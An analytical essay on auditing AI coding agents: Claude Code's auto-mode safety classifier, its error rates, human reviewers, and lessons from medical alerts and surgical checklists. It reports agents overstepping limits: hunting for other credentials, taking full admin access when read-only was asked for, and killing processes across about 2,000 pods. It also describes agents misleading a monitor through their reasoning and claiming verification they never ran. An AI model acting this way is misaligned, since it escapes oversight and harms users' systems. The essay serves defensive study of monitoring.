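When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The person isn't interrupted, and Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds an alternative. If every false block ended the session instead, a false-block rate of 0.4% would give a session with 500 harmless classified actions about an 87% chance of ending early, assuming the errors are independent.

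Cheap retries make it worthwhile to check even actions that are very unlikely to be wrong. Suppose a check costs 2 cents and a retry costs 10 cents, with $5 at stake and the full pipeline's error rates. Under the audit rule, the check is worthwhile once the probability of an error exceeds about 0.5%, compared with 23% for the $0.50 reviewer in the earlier examples. The 2 cents is an assumption, because Anthropic says only that the classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per call.

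Cheap retries also weaken the case for the second stage. If a false alarm costs 10 cents, the second stage saves money only if each extra action it misses causes a loss of less than about $8. But Claude Code goes back to asking the person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. With the first stage alone, false alarms would reach 20 after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Long sessions without the second stage would therefore keep returning to the prompts that auto mode was meant to replace.

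*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective, but false alarms alone could explain it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless classified actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

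### People and the classifier on the same commands

In its August 2026 post, Anthropic describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research company. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. That command never ran, whatever the tester chose. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered.

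The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If a person like these testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw very few prompts might do better, because the testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

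Fatigue during the session may explain that fall, but it can't explain why the testers missed about 83% of the commands early on. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or found the commands hard to interpret. The fall could also be partly a selection effect, because testers who approve everything quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

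People would probably have done better on their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have helped the classifier, since most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March involved the question of what the user had authorised. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either reviewer blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

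Willison (2026), a developer commenting on Anthropic's announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He accepts that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. The 11% is a reasonable objection to relying on auto mode alone to protect something valuable. If an agent attempted ten such commands, each with an independent 11% chance of passing, at least one would get through about 69% of the time.

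Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm it contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each tool call by hand when working on production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, which could raise their harm rate even if manual review is no less effective.

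Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Given the tester study, that advice seems to make sense only if people review a rare, serious action more carefully than they review one prompt among dozens.

### Single prompts and whole plans

There is some evidence that they do. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan comes up less often than a prompt, and it describes the whole approach before the agent has changed anything. In the mailing-list example, a plan to delete "everyone who cancelled in the past twelve months" would have shown the user the misreading in plain words, whereas the prompt for the deletion itself might have shown only a command and 140 addresses.

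The two rates don't measure how many errors people catch, though. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that lists files. Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans users approve.

Even so, the difference is a good reason to use people for fewer, larger checks. If someone will read only five requests carefully in an afternoon, the builder should show them the plan and the four most serious actions rather than whichever commands come first. At two of the companies in Vorwerck's account, engineers keep control of one class of serious action, the messages an agent sends to other people on their behalf.

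Approving a plan doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. An agent could follow a sensible plan to delete old local branches and still use a pattern that matches too many. Claude Code lets the user approve a plan and then run it in auto mode, so a person can judge the approach while the classifier checks the individual commands.

### Errors that the agent might not doubt

Besides the branch deletion, Anthropic's log includes cases in which an agent misjudged what it was allowed to do. One agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials, which the user might have meant for a different task. Another prepared to share a script for debugging by uploading it to an outside service, although the user might have considered the script confidential.

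Anthropic describes newer cases that auto mode stopped inside the company. One agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. Another agent, in a long session, tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

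Several of these actions would probably have done what the agent intended. Full administrative control includes access to billing, for example, so that agent might well have reported a high chance of success. A trigger that watches for errors might have fired after the failed login, but Anthropic describes no earlier sign of trouble in the billing case. Anthropic doesn't report how confident any of these agents were, so their confidence is an inference.

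Anthropic distinguishes these overeager actions from honest mistakes, such as assuming that a shared resource was set up for testing. An agent that makes this mistake has little reason to doubt itself, because its action would be harmless if the resource really were for testing.

The classifier can catch both kinds of error even when the agent shows no doubt, because it compares the action with what the user asked for. But it can also misread the request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not clearly asked for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

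Under the current documentation, a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch to overwrite. If the user says to wait for a review before deploying, the agent's own judgment that the condition has been met doesn't lift the restriction. These rules address the right problem, but Anthropic's documentation includes no miss rate for them.

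### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning

Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls before the classifier reads the transcript. Otherwise, the agent might mislead the classifier by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion or that a job definitely belonged to the user.

Anthropic tested two alternatives. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. When it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic doesn't give the size of these differences. It also describes adding the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so the test doesn't show how much of the worse performance came from the agent's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript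 is also easier to read.

Without this material, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it, which the in-car assistant's identifier gate could have checked. In the mailing-list example, the classifier might receive the command to delete 140 addresses but not the search that produced them, because Anthropic now also leaves out read-only lookups. It could not then detect the wrong dates.

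An audit of reasoning has to include what this classifier leaves out. SAVER's auditor, for instance, couldn't have found the guessed seating capacity without the chain of reasoning that contained it. To reduce the risk that a fluent explanation sways the auditor, a builder could use two reviews. One would judge the action against the user's request without seeing the agent's explanation, and the other would search the explanation for faults. If the action had to pass both, a persuasive explanation couldn't get it approved after it failed the first review. This would cause more false alarms, since either review could block a harmless action.

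### Independent tests on harder cases

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many requests were vague about the target, but each had a fixed list of targets that the user had authorised. The agent, Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these were unsafe.

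Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 were project edits, which auto mode exempts from review. The classifier reviewed the other 91 (64% coverage) and blocked 27 of them (a 30% detection rate). Auto mode therefore stopped 19% of the unsafe actions (0.64 × 0.30), and even a perfect classifier would have stopped only 64%. The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it reviewed (32%). On the branch tasks, it let through 17 of 22 unsafe actions, although Anthropic gives its own branch case as an example of what auto mode blocks.

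Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Their tasks deliberately place authorised and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also tested an earlier version of auto mode and used a Claude model to label the actions, although a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. The study shows that the classifier can do badly on ambiguous requests, where an agent might also be confidently wrong, but it doesn't show how often auto mode fails in normal use.

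In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with models from other companies as both agent and classifier. Their 682 coding tasks included some deliberate attacks as well as ordinary mistakes. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. The share of tasks completed safely was also lower with auto mode, at 44.0% compared with 57.4%, so denials may sometimes set the agent back more than a quick retry would. But the run without approval used different agent software, which could explain part of both differences.

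Wu and colleagues argue that reviewers miss harm because the text of a command doesn't determine its effect. The command `make clean` runs whatever steps a project lists under "clean", which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action's real effect, but the classifier often doesn't have access to the file that determines that effect.

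To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but the tool that the command ran did damage in only one of them. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions, and 62.7% of the harmful versions ended in damage. Their method runs the command in a sandbox first, reports what changed, and lets a model decide whether to keep the result. When it replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, damage fell to 6.9% of the harmful versions and false blocks fell to 2.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, so most of the reduction in false blocks came from the report.

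Claude Code already gives its classifier a little evidence of this kind. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether there is any. A trial run provides more evidence, but is useful only for effects the harness can undo. The harness can restore a deleted folder from a snapshot, but it can't recall an email to 2,300 people, so a reviewer still has to judge the email before the agent sends it.

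## Studies of people deciding whether to check

Experiments on AI agents have rarely, if ever, recorded confidence, requests for a check and errors together. Researchers have recorded all three in people, mostly doctors, and a few laboratory studies have changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy. Hospitals have also long used computer alerts that interrupt doctors and checklists that surgical teams must complete.

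### Doctors who were sure of wrong diagnoses

In 2013, Meyer and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in which 118 general internists each diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. The information came in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After each stage, the doctors gave up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the last stage, they listed any further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference material.

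The doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. As confidence rose, requests for further diagnostic tests fell. The doctors requested more reference material for the harder cases. But they generally didn't seek more tests or consultations for them, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an interview with one of the researchers by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals.

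This is close to what a builder would fear in an agent, that it would call a check too rarely. The doctors' confidence differed by less than one point between cases they got right about half the time and cases they almost never got right, so a confidence threshold would have done little to distinguish the two. The doctors only stated what they would request, though, and might behave differently with a real patient.

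Another experiment gives a rough measure of how well doctors' requests for help would work as a trigger for audits. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents (doctors training in a specialty) wanted to consult at least one extra resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. If each request had triggered an audit, the audits would have covered 68% of the errors. The residents wanted help in 63% of all cases, and auditing that many at random would have covered about 63% of the errors.

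The wider medical evidence is less consistent. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung (2025), in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies and found little evidence that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy. Some studies found overconfidence and others underconfidence. In one study, hospital doctors with lower confidence ordered more tests, but another study linked higher confidence to more referrals to specialists. Some referrals may not be requests for a check, because the doctor may already be sure which specialist the patient needs.

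A little knowledge can also discourage people from checking. In one experiment in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people given a brief introduction to the relevant knowledge sought further information less often than people given no introduction, by about 15 percentage points, and less often than people given a longer one, by about 22 points. An agent that has just run a single search might be in a similar position.

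### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

Confidence may not itself have influenced the requests in Meyer and colleagues' study, because some feature of a case could have made a doctor both more confident and less inclined to order tests. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) addressed this problem with a task that let them change confidence separately from accuracy.

Desender, Boldt and Yeung briefly showed people eight coloured shapes and asked whether the average colour was closer to red or to blue. The task gets harder when the average is nearer the midpoint, or when the eight colours are more varied. These two harder versions can be set so that people are equally accurate in both but less confident when the colours are more varied. When 20 people were allowed to seek further information before deciding, they did so more often in the version that lowered their confidence. A second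 experiment with 50 people, planned and registered in advance, gave the same result.

This is good evidence that confidence affects whether people check, at least in simple visual tasks. If the same is true of harder decisions, overconfident people will check less often than their accuracy warrants.

*A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which people gained 5 points for a correct answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for taking a second, easier look. In this very simple form of the audit rule, a second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points, because a correct answer scored 10 points more than a wrong one.

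The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish high from low confidence in recordings of brain activity. The same classifier predicted when people would pay for a second look, but only from activity after their first answer. The analysis included just 15 people. The two versions of the task did not produce different levels of confidence this time, so the study doesn't repeat the comparison at equal accuracy.

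People's confidence may be a poorer guide outside the laboratory. *Confidence-driven information seeking is suboptimal in the context of fake news*, an online study of 314 US citizens, tested whether the same mechanism helps people judge news stories and concluded that it is suboptimal for that task.

### Contrary evidence after a confident decision

High confidence can also make a check less useful once somebody has called it. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020), participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, rated their confidence, saw a second cloud, and gave a final answer. The second cloud always moved in the correct direction, so anyone who had made a mistake received evidence against it.

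Rollwage and colleagues tried to raise confidence without improving accuracy by showing more dots moving in the correct direction and more moving the opposite way. Among 28 people, average confidence rose by only 2.4 percentage points, while accuracy stayed about the same. People whose confidence rose more also tended to show a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69). The researchers found the same relationship in two further groups.

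A confident person might not change their mind for two reasons. They may have seen strong evidence for "left", in which case they should need strong evidence for "right" before switching. They may also give contrary evidence less weight than it deserves. Rollwage and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to people's answers and response times and found both effects, though the second was stronger. In 25 people whose brain activity they recorded, high confidence strengthened the processing of confirming evidence and largely eliminated the processing of contrary evidence.

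For an agent, even the reasonable effect can be enough to defeat an audit. Suppose a reviewer detects 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, as in the earlier examples. If it flags an action, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly will end up with these estimates:

| Agent's confidence before the audit | Confidence after the reviewer flags the action |
|---|---|
| 35% | 4% |
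| 80% | 25% |
| 92% | 49% |
| 99% | 89% |

If an agent claims 92% confidence but is right only 35% of the time, it will give a flagged action about a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 4%. If it claims 99%, it will probably dismiss the flag as a false alarm. These mistakes occur even when the agent weighs the check's verdict correctly, and any bias like the one Rollwage and colleagues found would make them worse.

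This is another reason for a binding verdict like the one *VReAct* proposes. Alternatively, the harness could send the disagreement to a person, or calculate the updated probability itself, using the agent's record of past successes rather than its stated confidence.

Language models may not have the same bias as people. The dot task involved no argument or explanation, and Rollwage and colleagues note that ignoring new evidence can be useful when it is misleading. A simple test would be to give an agent the same correct objection after high-confidence and low-confidence errors and compare how often it changes its action.

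#### Asking people to think again

According to Aiyer and colleagues, asking doctors to reflect without guidance doesn't seem to improve their accuracy or calibration, but explicitly telling them to consider alternative diagnoses improved both in one study.

Even specific instructions can fail. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students had to generate alternatives to their first diagnosis. They kept the first one in 83% of cases, and when they switched, they were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to fix a wrong one. They could often name the right alternative but seldom chose it. An agent may behave the same way, which is a reason to have someone else choose between the alternatives.

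People also tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, as the title of *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* suggests. This is another reason to let the reviewer read the user's original request, as Anthropic's advisor does.

### When doctors override computer alerts

Many hospitals use software that alerts doctors to possible problems with a prescription, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, and doctors can override these alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of such software, cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

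A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. In about 60% of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would do as the alert recommended, either by monitoring the patient (33%) or by adjusting the dose (27.1%). The high approval rates for Claude Code's permission prompts are similarly hard to interpret.

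Some overrides are dangerous. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 95% and gave no reason for 37.7%. In a sample of 307 alerts that the researchers assessed, drug allergy warnings were the kind doctors most often overrode inappropriately. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that, after enough false alarms, doctors can start overriding alerts out of habit and miss the warnings that matter.

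Override rates can also be low. In another Saudi study, *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, doctors overrode only about 22% of alerts in the emergency department and 29% in outpatient clinics. Differences in the alerts, the doctors or the way each system counts an override may explain the lower rates.

#### Fewer alerts

People seem less likely to accept an alert the more alerts they get. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. If that is a relative fall, a doctor who accepts the first alert half the time would accept the fifth about 12% of the time.

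The review of prescribing software describes one large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Later inspection showed that 92% of them were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. Alerts then fell by 75%, and doctors accepted them more readily.

A higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that patients suffered less harm, because the new criteria may also have removed some useful warnings. Losing a few can still be worthwhile if doctors act on more of those that remain. Suppose each admission produces 48 alerts, four of them important, and doctors change a prescription in response to 13% of alerts, whether or not they matter. Doctors then act on about 0.5 important alerts per admission. If a redesign leaves 12 alerts, three of them important, and doctors act on 40%, they act on 1.2 important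 alerts per admission, more than twice as many as before.

Ranking alerts by severity helps only if the top rank is reliable. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study by Edrees and colleagues in which doctors overrode 87.3% of alerts at the highest severity. More than half of the alerts were about combining ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, with other drugs that can disturb heart rhythm, and doctors overrode 96.5% of those. A builder who labels every deletion "high risk" could expect similar behavior from users. Removing the prompts for harmless deletions would probably help more than strengthening the warning on every deletion.

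### Surgical checklists and the boxes people tick

A checklist removes the decision about whether to check. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, and the team is supposed to complete it for every operation, however confident the surgeon is. *Surgical checklists* reports that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36% in a 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues. A 2014 study of hospitals in Ontario found no significant benefit.

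One explanation is that hospitals can introduce a checklist without their staff really using it. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists. They found that teams went through the checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it wasn't. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that teams fully completed a 22-item version in only 39% of 11,151 cases.

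Poor adherence can hide a real benefit. Suppose a fully completed checklist prevents 30% of deaths and a partial one prevents none. If teams complete it in 39% of operations, and those operations are as risky as the rest, total deaths fall by about 12%, which is much harder to distinguish from chance than a 30% fall. However, deaths fell significantly in the study with 39% full completion, where the median team completed 16 of the 22 items, so partial use may have some value.

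Comparing operations with and without a completed checklist doesn't settle whether completing it prevents deaths. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links adherence to lower mortality after heart surgery. But a team may skip items because the patient is close to death and there is no time, in which case the patient's condition explains both the incomplete checklist and the higher risk of death.

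The other dispute concerns study design. If researchers compare death rates before and after hospitals adopt a checklist, they may credit the checklist with improvements that came from new equipment, better training or other safety work. Hospitals that help test a checklist may also train their staff more thoroughly than hospitals that adopt it under a general policy. For both reasons, the 2009 result could overestimate what a province-wide policy would achieve.

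*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study by Ramsay and colleagues of all admissions to acute hospitals in Scotland between 2000 and 2014. Surgical mortality fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

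The case for surgical checklists is still fairly good when staff carry them out properly. A rule requiring a check, or a record that one took place, is much weaker evidence that anybody looked for an error.

### Tiredness and formality in agents

A program that reviews an agent's reasoning need not tire as a doctor does, and the classifier in Anthropic's tester study did not get worse as the prompts accumulated. Fatigue is therefore a reason to limit how often an audit interrupts a person, but not how often one program reviews another. However, an agent whose context contains ten objections that turned out to be wrong may give less weight to the eleventh. A builder could test for this by varying the number of earlier false alarms.

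An agent can treat a required check as a formality. It could call an advisor before reading anything, or write that it has verified a result without running a test. Both would look like compliance in a log that counts only calls, much as an inaccurate checklist looks complete in a hospital's records.

A harness has an advantage over a hospital because it can hold a command until a reviewer approves it, and cancel the approval if the agent then edits the command. It can't make the reviewer examine the command carefully, but the builder can test how carefully the reviewer checks by occasionally submitting actions with known errors, which the harness never runs. If the reviewer catches 30 out of 50, its detection rate on errors like these is about 60%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The planted errors should include plausible misreadings of a user's request, since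 a reviewer that catches every obviously destructive command may still approve a command based on a misreading.
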